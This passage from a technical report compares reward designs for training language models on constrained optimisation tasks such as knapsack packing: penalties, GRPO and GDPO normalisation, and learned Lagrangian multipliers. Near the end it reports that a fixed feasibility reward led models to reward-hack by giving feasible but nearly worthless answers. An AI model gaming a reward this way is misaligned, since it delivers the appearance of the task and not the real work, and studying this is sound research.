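The format term cancels if both answers have the correct layout. The table gives the break-even probability for an ambitious answer that matches the reference ($a = 1$).

| Penalty $P$ | Safe answer has quality 0.5 | Safe answer has quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
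| 1.5 (Forge) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The Forge-trained model's feasible answers averaged about half the reference, so a safe quality of 0.5 is realistic. With Forge's penalty, that model should try for the reference only if its chance of success is above 80%. The threshold rises as the safe answer improves. A model that reliably finds the packing worth 25 would need a 98.5% chance of staying within capacity before trying for 26.

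The calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but $p$ can rise as the model practises. If ambitious answers start out feasible 60% of the time and the threshold is 80%, training makes them rarer, and the model may stop producing them before it learns to do them well. Starting with easy instances, as Li and colleagues do, should help because $p$ is higher on those instances.

The right penalty depends on how people will use the model. If they take one answer and an infeasible one is worthless but harmless, $P = 0$ matches their interests. A positive penalty makes sense if an infeasible plan does damage, for example when depot staff discover only on the day that a truck is overloaded. If a program draws eight answers and keeps the best feasible one, much more risk is worthwhile. With independent failures, eight ambitious attempts beat a safe answer of quality 0.5 whenever $p$ is above 8.3%. Failures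 cluster on hard instances, so the real threshold would be higher, but probably still far below 80%.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this argument directly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or turns, which acts as the constraint. The tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python, and BabyAI, a text-based grid world. One reward gave 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise. Another was the same except that it gave −1 for exceeding the budget.

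An agent that is about to run out of budget can stop, which earns 0 under both rewards, or carry on. Carrying on is worthwhile at any chance of success if there is no penalty, but only above one half if the penalty is 1. The version with the penalty generally stayed within budget most often, but it solved fewer tasks within budget on average. Its success rate was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the version without a penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make the model hesitate near the limit.

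The penalised version was the outright best method at 16% of budgets and the unpenalised one at 12%, but the unpenalised one was within two points of the best more often (40% against 26%). Each setting used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The same experiments show that infeasible attempts are useful for training. When Lamb and colleagues instead stopped each rollout at the budget, the success rate was 7.6 points below the best. If a rollout runs over budget and gets 0, the algorithm can discourage what it did, including the steps taken after the budget ran out, which a truncated rollout does not contain. This suggests keeping infeasible answers in the group and scoring them low instead of filtering them out.

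### Weights versus conditioning

If the model seems to be neglecting the hard term, a designer might reduce the weight of the easy one. Liu and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. Their easy term was 1 if the response stayed within 4,000 tokens, and their hard term was 1 if the answer was correct.

With equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of 500 training steps. Its accuracy fell during those steps and recovered only later. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with smaller weights on length. In other runs, it kept that weight at 1 but gave the length reward only for correct answers.

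The table shows results on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. GDPO, the team's variant of GRPO, normalises the rewards separately before adding them. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the limit.

| Length reward | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
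| Weight 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| Weight 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Weight 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Weight 1, correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight 0.25, correct answers only | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses broke the length limit, and accuracy moved by only a point or two. Under GRPO, this is partly because the weight has no effect in many groups. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, each reward in the group is either 0 or the length weight. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so a weight of 0.25 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1, and training pushes the model towards short wrong answers just as hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising, and changing them had little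 effect there too.

When only correct answers can earn the length reward, a group of wrong answers doesn't train the model to be brief. With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy to 57.7%, 4.6 points higher than the plain sum, and was the only setting at full weight that beat the untrained model. It also prevented most of the early drop in correctness. Liu and colleagues conclude that conditioning rewards enforces priorities more reliably than weighting them.

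The paper's results support this for GDPO but not clearly for GRPO. Under GRPO, a weight of 0.25 gave the same AIME accuracy as conditioning at full weight, with far fewer responses over the limit (4.9% against 29.2%). Across the paper's five benchmarks, the smaller weight gave slightly higher accuracy (68.8% against 68.3%). One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little. Conditioning also relaxes the limit considerably under either algorithm, which is acceptable only if the limit is a preference rather than a requirement.

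A length limit is a fair stand-in for a feasibility constraint in some ways. A program can check whether an answer meets it, it competes with the main goal, and a trivial answer satisfies it easily, since a short guess is much like a nearly empty knapsack. But a correct proof of 5,000 tokens is still correct, while an overfull knapsack is useless, so a 12% violation rate would be much worse in packing than it is here. The limit was also the same for every problem, whereas knapsack capacities differ between instances and a model has to do some arithmetic to respect them.

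Liu and colleagues make the easy reward depend on the hard one, whereas Li and colleagues make the hard reward, quality, depend on the easier one, feasibility. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, a model can therefore still get the feasibility reward with item 0 alone.

The closer equivalent of the NVIDIA design would give Forge's format point only to answers with a quality ratio of at least, say, 0.9. Item 0 alone would then get 0.15, and packing B would still get 1.96. With a safe quality of 0.5 and the same penalty of 1.5, the break-even probability for an ambitious answer would fall from 0.80 to 0.57. Neither team tested this change, and few early rollouts would earn the format point, so it probably suits a model that already writes readable, feasible answers.

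### Shifting weight during training

If the easy terms matter most at the start and quality matters most later, the weights could change over time. The simplest approach is to set the schedule in advance, for example by moving weight from format to quality over the first thousand updates, but the designer then has to guess how fast the model will learn.

Several papers from 2026 use the rewards to set the weights. *SAW* (2026) tends to give more weight early in training to rewards that vary a lot relative to their average. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools, the format reward levelled off sooner with SAW than with GDPO alone. That is a modest benefit, since models tend to learn format quickly anyway. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes reweighting according to how saturated each reward is, so that training concentrates on what the model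 hasn't yet learned.

GRPO already removes some of the format term's influence without a schedule. When every rollout in a group passes the format check, the format term is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels it. Lowering the term's weight therefore affects only groups in which an occasional rollout fails the check. In those groups, the format term is the only thing that keeps the layout from deteriorating, so a schedule that lowers its weight to zero risks making the model lose the formatting it had learned.

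A rule that can raise a weight again is safer. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses five rewards to train a system that suggests follow-up edits to an image. After each batch, the program compares the average length reward and the share of outputs below a minimum level of diversity with their targets, and adjusts the weights for length and diversity. The other three weights stay fixed, which limits how far the adjustment can distort the overall goal.

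### Learning the penalty

Lagrangian methods are a more principled version of the same idea. The designer states how often the model may break each constraint, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = J_R - \sum_k \lambda_k \,(J_{C_k} - d_k)$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_{C_k}$ is the share of rollouts that break constraint $k$, and $d_k$ is the permitted share. Training updates the model to increase $\mathcal{L}$. After each batch, the multiplier $\lambda_k$ goes up if the share of violations is above $d_k$ and down if it is below.

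The multiplier plays the same part as $P$ in the break-even formula, if infeasible answers otherwise earn nothing. Solving that formula for the penalty gives

$$P = \frac{pa - s}{1-p}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, a designer who wants ambitious answers only when they are at least 95% likely to be feasible needs a penalty of 9. Raising the threshold to 99% requires a penalty of 49. These penalties are hard to guess and change as the model improves, so it is much easier to choose a permitted violation rate.

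Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a driving benchmark, where a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model plans a car's path. The benchmark's own score is a product, so any at-fault collision, departure from the drivable area or similar violation sets it to zero. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of progress, comfort and other measures. The constrained runs allowed a 1% violation rate. The table shows results on real scenes from a difficult test set. In the three runs that combine separate terms, the algorithm normalised each term before applying its weight.

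| Training reward | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Progress | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| The benchmark's product | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

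Only the learned multipliers improved on the starting model. Both weighted sums produced faster and less careful driving, even though the tuned version put 80% of its weight on staying in the drivable area. PPO with learned multipliers reached 0.737, so the benefit doesn't depend on GRPO.

Training on the benchmark's own product lowered the benchmark score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a learning signal whenever a violation reduces the reward to zero. The break-even formula suggests that the product also encouraged risk-taking, because it amounts to $P = 0$. The model did make more progress and have more collisions. But a risk that raises the average product in training should not lower it in testing, so the harder test scenes or unstable training must also have contributed.

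The constrained model didn't meet its targets on the test scenes either. It stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, below the 99% target, and made less progress than before training. A permitted rate applies to the training data and isn't guaranteed on new instances.

On grade-school word problems, Girgis and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by making brevity the main reward and treating correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 88.7% accuracy with responses averaging 257 tokens, compared with 76.8% and 127 tokens under GDPO. The accuracy advantage was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 80.2% against 77.0%. These results fit the NVIDIA finding that an easy reward is less harmful when the hard one has to be satisfied first.

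Lamb and colleagues found less benefit from learning the penalty. They learned a separate one for each budget, because a single permitted rate of overspending lets a model break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. With the learned penalty alone, success rates averaged 7.5 points below the best method, a worse result than giving 0 for overspending. Adding a second penalty that grew with the size of the overspend cut the gap to 2.9 points, the smallest of any method but only 0.4 points better than giving 0.

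The experiments may disagree because they used different baselines. The simple rule in the budget experiments already withheld all reward from violations, which left little for a learned penalty to correct. The driving experiments mostly compared learned multipliers with sums in which a car could leave the road and still earn points for progress. Optimisation rewards that count quality only for feasible answers are closer to the budget experiments. For those rewards, a fixed penalty of zero or slightly more is a sensible default, and a learned penalty is mainly useful when someone needs a particular violation rate.

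Pooling also causes a problem for optimisation, because a model could meet a 5% target by always packing small knapsacks correctly and overfilling most large ones, if large ones are rare enough in the training data. Separate targets for each problem type and size would prevent this, but each multiplier would then be updated from fewer rollouts and adjust more slowly.

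## How normalising within a group changes each term's influence

A designer puts weights on rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, a term's influence also depends on how much it varies within the group. Girgis and colleagues work out the relationship. If the total reward is a weighted sum, GRPO's advantage for rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_{k,i}$$

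Here $w_k$ is the designer's weight for term $k$, $\sigma_k$ is that term's standard deviation within the group, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total. The normalised term $z_{k,i}$ is the number of standard deviations by which rollout $i$ lies above the group's average on term $k$. The term's effective weight is $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, which changes from group to group.

The knapsack answers show how large the changes can be. Their Forge totals are 2.00 for A (the best packing), 1.96 for B (one unit short of it), 1.15 for C (item 0 alone), −0.50 for D (overfull) and −2.50 for E (unreadable). The knapsack figures below are original calculations using the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers in the group.

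### Terms that cancel

When a group consists of answers A, B and C, all three earn the format point, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The advantages are 0.76, 0.66 and −1.41 with or without the format point, and would be the same if it were worth 100 points. None of the three answers receives the infeasibility penalty either, so the update depends only on the quality ratio.

A format reward has no effect on the advantages in any group where it is constant, even though it may well make up most of the total reward. By contrast, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) argue in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* that a format reward which saturates early dominates the total and dilutes more informative rewards such as accuracy.

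The format term still counts in groups with an occasional format failure, and such groups can be common. If 1% of answers fail the format check independently, about 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one failure.

### A lone feasible answer

Suppose a group contains one feasible answer and three copies of the overfull knapsack D. If the feasible answer is A, the optimal packing, its total is 2.50 points above the others. If it is C, which packs only item 0, the gap is 1.65. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap, so in both cases the feasible answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each copy of D has −0.58. Training therefore reinforces C as strongly as it would reinforce A.

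In a group of $G$ answers, one good answer among identical bad ones gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.87 for a group of 16. The quality ratio does not affect the advantage until the group contains a second feasible answer.

The size of the infeasibility penalty also cancels out in such a group, which weakens the link between the penalty and the model's caution. The earlier break-even chance of 80% for an ambitious answer came from average rewards, and GRPO's threshold is lower. The table gives the chance of success at which the ambitious answers' advantages average zero. It again compares a safe answer of quality 0.5 with an ambitious one that matches the reference if feasible, and assumes that each kind makes up half of every group.

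| Penalty | From average rewards | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Forge) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the lead of ambitious answers when they all succeed, because the rewards are close together, and shrinks the penalty when one fails, because the rewards are spread out. In groups of four, raising the penalty sixfold therefore barely changes the threshold. Larger groups come closer to the threshold calculated from average rewards because their standard deviations vary less between groups. A designer who wants a cautious model can't rely on the size of the penalty alone.

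### How one format failure rescues a trivial answer

In the group of A, B and C, the nearly empty knapsack C has an advantage of −1.41, so training makes it less likely. Adding the unreadable answer E lowers the group's mean from 1.71 to 0.65, which is below C's total of 1.15. C's advantage becomes +0.27, so training now makes it more likely. If the fourth answer is the overfull knapsack D instead, C's advantage is exactly zero.

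The effective weights show how E affects the quality term. The table splits the Forge total into the format term, the infeasibility penalty and the quality ratio, which counts as zero for infeasible answers.

| Group | Format | Infeasibility penalty | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, E | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

E also reduces A's lead over B from 0.10 to 0.02, so the group provides almost no information about which of the good packings is better.

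Reinforcing C can be reasonable, because a readable, feasible answer is above average for a model that often fails to produce one, and A and B are still reinforced more strongly. Suppose the model's readable answers are A, B and C in equal shares. C's total reward is then above the model's average whenever more than 13% of all answers are unreadable. If the failures are overfull knapsacks instead, the threshold is 25%. One failure makes up 25% of a group of four but only 6% of a group of 16, so C would usually stay below average in the larger group.

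These thresholds suggest another reason to start with easy instances. Li and colleagues adjusted their easy instances until a baseline model succeeded on 70 to 90% of them, and their hard instances until it succeeded on 10 to 40%. By this rough estimate, a trivial packing would score well above average on the hard instances and mostly below average on the easy ones.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation would not make C negative again, because the sign depends only on the mean. It would help when a group has only one feasible answer, since A would get 1.88 and C only 1.24.

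### Normalising each term separately

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which normalises the terms before adding them. For prompt $i$, rollout $j$ and term $k$, it first computes a separate advantage:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mu_k^{(i)}}{\sigma_k^{(i)}}$$

where $\mu_k^{(i)}$ and $\sigma_k^{(i)}$ are the term's mean and standard deviation within the group. It then adds the advantages, with the designer's weights:

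$$A^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}$$

Finally, it subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation. The mean is already zero, so this step only rescales the sums. This keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds terms. Without this step, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

The paper gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one rollout receives neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it receives one reward or both. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation; with the population version, the advantage would be 1.) GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both, so it reinforces passing two checks more strongly than passing one.

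In another example, Liu and colleagues wrongly state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages when three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO's are also zero, because the normalised values for the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel. With two equally weighted terms, GDPO separates answers with the same total only if the terms have different spreads within the group.

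### Results on tool calling

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, in which the model chooses software functions and fills in their parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the function names, parameter names and values matched the expected ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

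| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved both measures, though by less for the larger model. When the team dropped the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never learned the format, which they take as a sign of unstable training. The size of the rewards may also be a factor, since format rewards can differ by at most 1 point and correctness rewards by up to 6. In groups where correctness barely varies, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the format difference, which stays small without the division.

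In the team's length-limit experiment on competition mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps of GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Final accuracy on AIME was 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO, compared with 29.8% before training. On this benchmark, GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused while shortening the responses.

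### GDPO on the knapsack group

GDPO needs separate terms, and it isn't obvious how to separate Forge's. The quality ratio is undefined for an unreadable or infeasible answer, so the designer has to choose a value to use instead. The table shows the equally weighted sums for the group A, B, C and E before the batch step, with GRPO's advantages for comparison. The two methods' values are on different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within each row are comparable.

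| Method | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the Forge total | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.27 | −1.70 |
| GDPO on Forge's two terms as published | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.58 | −3.36 |
| GDPO on format, feasibility and quality, with zero quality for E | 2.19 | 2.10 | 0.33 | −4.63 |
| GDPO on the same three, with quality normalised over feasible answers only | 1.91 | 1.81 | −0.26 | −3.46 |

GDPO does not help when applied to Forge's two published terms. C gets about two fifths as much reinforcement as A, slightly more than under GRPO. Splitting the score into three terms reduces C's share but leaves it positive, because C is rewarded once for being readable and again for being feasible, while E's zero lowers the average against which C's poor quality is compared.

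C turns negative only when the quality term compares feasible answers with one another. E then doesn't affect the term's mean or spread, so C's quality score is −1.41, as it was before E joined the group. One drawback of this version is that when a group has only two feasible answers, they get quality scores of +1 and −1 however close they are in quality.

When a group has only one feasible answer, GDPO also fails to distinguish a good answer from a trivial one. Each term has only two values in that group, so normalising the terms separately cancels the size of the gap between those values, just as normalising the total does in GRPO.

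### What the designer's weights still control

Under GDPO, multiplying a reward by a positive constant has no effect. Forge's format term of plus or minus 1 would be equivalent to a 0.1 bonus, and only the weights applied after normalisation would matter. GDPO can therefore greatly increase the influence of a small term. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 fails the format check, and quality is unrelated to format and has a standard deviation of 0.4. Under GRPO, a 0.1 format bonus has an effective weight of about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for quality, while GDPO gives the two terms equal weight.

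Under GDPO, the gap between passing and failing a check is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of the group that passes. The gap is smallest, at 2, when half the answers pass, and reaches 4.1 when 15 out of 16 do. A format term therefore gains influence within individual groups as failures become rare, until no answer fails and the term cancels. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that GDPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which stabilises a format reward that barely varies. The constant prevents division by zero when every answer passes, but it is far too small to limit the term's influence when one answer fails.

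### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Four months before GDPO, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same separate normalisation of rewards, but without the batch step. The paper proves that under GRPO, rewards with more variance are more strongly correlated with the advantage. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising the rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

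A test on translation from English into Japanese used one reward for accuracy and another, more variable one for readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in simple English. Normalising the two rewards separately gave scores of 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model acting as judge preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

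Several later projects adopted the approach for similar reasons. *Decomposer* (2026), which turns musical scores into programs, uses GDPO because rewards with high variance can dominate a sum. *LightningRL* (2026) normalises the rewards for correctness and generation speed separately, and reports far fewer pairs of answers with almost identical advantages. Chen and colleagues report about 2% higher accuracy on visual questions with GDPO than with GRPO.

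Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that GRPO cannot distinguish between answers whose rewards add up to the same total. This is appropriate if the designer chose the weights so that equal totals represent equally good answers. But the plain weighted sum gave the same score to the overfull knapsack and the nearly empty one, which the designer would want to tell apart.

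GDPO does not always improve on GRPO by much. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026, *CorrGRPO*) trained coding models of four sizes with seven reward terms. GDPO's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's for the largest model, but the two methods differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller ones.

Their own method leaves the differences from the mean reward unchanged and divides them by the square root of the summed correlations between all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. When only one term varies, the divisor is 1, so in the knapsack example a lone feasible answer would get an advantage of 1.88 if it were optimal and 1.24 if it were C. But C would still get a positive advantage in the group with E, because the method doesn't change the mean.

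### Reducing the influence of mastered terms

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* criticises GDPO for letting a nearly saturated term keep its influence whenever it still varies within a group. Its remedy is to multiply each weight by the term's remaining room for improvement:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the term's average over the batch, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. The exponent $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO.

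This adjustment can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose format and feasibility are each 95% saturated across the batch and quality is at 50%. With $\gamma = 1$ and zero quality for E, C's sum changes from +0.33 to −0.35, without a special rule for undefined quality. If the model starts making more format errors, the batch average for format falls and the format weight rises again, but it may not rise fast enough.

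In mathematics tests with length and sometimes format as additional rewards, the method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME 2024. Each configuration had one training run, so chance could explain some of the smaller gains. The method also treats distance from the maximum reward as room for improvement, which overstates that room when a knapsack solution is scored against an unreachable bound.

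Format is not always the first term to saturate. On the tool-calling task, *SAW* shows that correctness levelled off quickly under GRPO while the format reward was still changing. A rule based on measured saturation can respond to this, but a schedule designed for format to saturate first would lower the wrong weight.

### Where separate normalisation is not enough

No method of normalising can make a constraint binding if the terms are still added together. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to assist caregivers, notes that under GDPO a conversation with a safety violation can still have a positive total advantage if its other rewards are high enough. An overfull knapsack with a high quality score could also have a positive total advantage.

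*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons with annotated training logs, recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. None of the four GDPO variants it describes beat a baseline that did this. The logs are weak evidence against separate normalisation itself, because one run was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory. But the advice agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that GDPO worked better when only correct answers could receive the length reward.

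GDPO separates the rewards but still spreads each one's advantage evenly over the whole response. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more of the advantage to the tokens most relevant to each reward. To find them, the model reprocesses its own response with and without the information that a given verifier checks, and the most relevant tokens are those whose predicted probabilities change most. Models trained this way learned faster and performed better than those trained with the comparison methods on database queries, tool calling and instructions with several constraints.

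In the knapsack example, this could assign C's format credit to the brackets and tags and its poor quality score to the choice of item 0. The model could then learn to keep the layout but drop the packing, even in a group where C's total advantage is positive. Nobody has reported testing this on optimisation problems, where the quality of a packing depends on all the chosen items together and the relevant tokens may be harder to identify.

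## What training does to feasibility and to solution quality

A model's average score can rise because its answers get better or because more of them become feasible. Benchmarks that count infeasible answers as zero mix the two effects, but a simple identity separates them:

$$\text{quality ratio} = \text{success rate} \times \text{average quality of the feasible answers}$$

The success rate is the share of instances answered with a feasible solution. Suppose a model packs five out of ten knapsacks within capacity, at 80% of the reference value on average. Its quality ratio is 40%, because infeasible answers count as zero. If training makes all ten packings feasible but their average value drops to 50% of the reference, the quality ratio rises to 50% even though the average feasible packing is worse. Dividing the quality ratio by the success rate gives the average for feasible answers, which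 falls from 80% to 50% in this example. The averages for feasible answers below were calculated this way for this report, except where a paper reports optimality gaps directly.

### More feasible answers of about the same quality

Li and colleagues tested their Forge model on 100 instances of each of ten tasks, using larger instances than in training. The travelling-salesman tests, for example, had 45 to 55 cities, compared with at most 45 in training. Training roughly tripled both the success rate and the quality ratio of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the average quality of its feasible answers stayed at about half the reference. The table shows each measure before and after training, with OpenAI's o3 for comparison.

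| Category | Success rate | Quality ratio | Quality of feasible answers | Same for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 11.0% → 89.7% | 3.1% → 27.8% | 28% → 31% | 89% |
| Meeting scheduling | 40.0% → 85.0% | 19.8% → 43.5% | 50% → 51% | 95% |
| Balanced bisection | 67.0% → 99.0% | 34.0% → 53.8% | 51% → 54% | 51% |
| Subset selection | 26.7% → 93.7% | 15.2% → 79.1% | 57% → 84% | 100% |
| Path planning | 3.5% → 98.2% | 1.0% → 28.9% | 29% → 29% | 88% |
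| Overall | 29.6% → 93.1% | 14.6% → 46.6% | 49% → 50% | 84% |

Only subset selection, which includes knapsack, clearly improved in quality. The overall figure slightly understates the improvement because the mix of answers changed. Scheduling and bisection accounted for 72% of the base model's overall success rate, and its feasible answers in those two categories were fairly good. After training, all five categories contributed about equally, including two with poor answers. With the categories weighted equally before and after training, average quality rises from 43% to 50%, and subset selection accounts for three quarters of that rise.

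The trained model found feasible answers slightly more often than o3, whose success rate was 91.5%, but o3's answers were much better. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode had a success rate of 88.8%, and its feasible answers averaged 90% of the reference. Much better answers were therefore possible, although both o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are 2025 models and don't show what current models can do. Li and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens during training, which may have given the small model too few tokens to compare candidate solutions.

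GPT-4o reached a success rate of 62.1% and a quality ratio of 36.2%, according to the paper's results table. The abstract lists its scores as 29.6% and 14.6%, but those are the untrained Qwen model's scores.

### Different instances behind each average

The averages before and after training cover different instances because they include only feasible answers. A weak model's feasible answers tend to come from easier instances, where good solutions are also easier to find. As the model learns to give feasible answers to harder instances, the lower quality of those answers pulls the average down and can hide an improvement on the easier ones. An average that stays at 50% is therefore compatible with some progress in optimisation.

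*FrontierOR* (2026) shows how misleading such averages can be. In this benchmark, models write programs to solve large planning problems from the operations research literature. Claude Fable 5's programs returned feasible solutions for 69% of instances, and for 60% the solution was also within 1% of the one found by Gurobi, a commercial solver. So about 87% of its feasible solutions were that close to Gurobi's. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 9% and 8%, so the share was about 89%. The much weaker model looks just as good at optimising because the average leaves out the many instances for which it returned no feasible solution.

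A model that rarely finds feasible answers can still find poor ones when it does. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote feasible schedules for 23.7% of instances when it answered directly, and their median optimality gap was 395.8%. With the paper's formal abstraction, it wrote feasible schedules for 55.3% of instances, and the median gap was zero. According to the paper, the two medians may reflect different instances.

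Comparing results on tasks where nearly every answer was feasible both before and after training avoids most of the problem, as does comparing the quality ratio, which covers every instance.

### Imitation produced fewer but better answers

Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the same base model by supervised learning on 10,000 solutions from the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, all with at least half the reference quality. Its success rate was only 56.8%, but its quality ratio was 43.0%, close to the 46.6% from reinforcement learning. Its feasible answers therefore averaged 76% of the reference quality.

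On graph and scheduling problems, the supervised model found better solutions on average to the instances it solved than the reinforcement-learning model did, so easier instances can't fully explain its lead. On graph problems, the supervised model had a success rate of 35.0% and a quality ratio of 29.3%, while the reinforcement-learning model had 89.7% and 27.8%. Even if the reinforcement-learning model's entire quality ratio had come from the instances that the supervised model solved, it would have averaged only 79% on them, compared with 84% for the supervised model. The same calculation for scheduling gives at most 69%, compared with 91%.

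However, the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the supervised model had a strong teacher and could learn from examples of up to 20,480 tokens, five times the response limit in reinforcement learning. The supervised model also lost general ability. Its average on five benchmarks in logic, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following fell from 50.4 to 38.4, while reinforcement learning raised the average to 53.6.

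Adding mathematics problems to the reinforcement learning raised the quality ratio somewhat, to 51.3%, but lowered the success rate slightly, to 91.3%. The change was largest in scheduling, where the quality ratio rose from 43.5% to 57.0% and the success rate fell from 85.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training reinforce each other. The extra data also meant more training, so the mathematics itself may not be the cause.

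### Taking quality out of the reward

Li and colleagues tested the optimality term by training one model with a fixed reward for any feasible answer and another without the heuristic's reference value.

| Reward | Success rate | Quality ratio | Quality of feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29.6% | 14.6% | 49% |
| Fixed reward for feasibility | 86.6% | 17.8% | 21% |
| No reference value | 76.2% | 25.6% | 34% |
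| Full Forge reward | 93.1% | 46.6% | 50% |

The fixed reward raised the success rate by 57 points but the quality ratio by only 3.2 points. If the instances the base model could already solve kept their quality, the newly solved ones averaged less than 6% of the reference. More likely, the model's answers to some of those earlier instances got worse. Either way, the model learned to give feasible but mostly very poor answers. The selection effect matters little when comparing this model with the Forge model, because their success rates are similar and the quality ratios cover all instances.

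Li and colleagues say that a fixed reward for feasibility tends to cause reward hacking early in training because feasible solutions are relatively easy to find. They give no examples of the resulting answers, but the low quality fits their description. By comparison, the full reward left the average quality of feasible answers about where it had started, so the optimality term may mainly have stopped quality from collapsing as feasibility rose.

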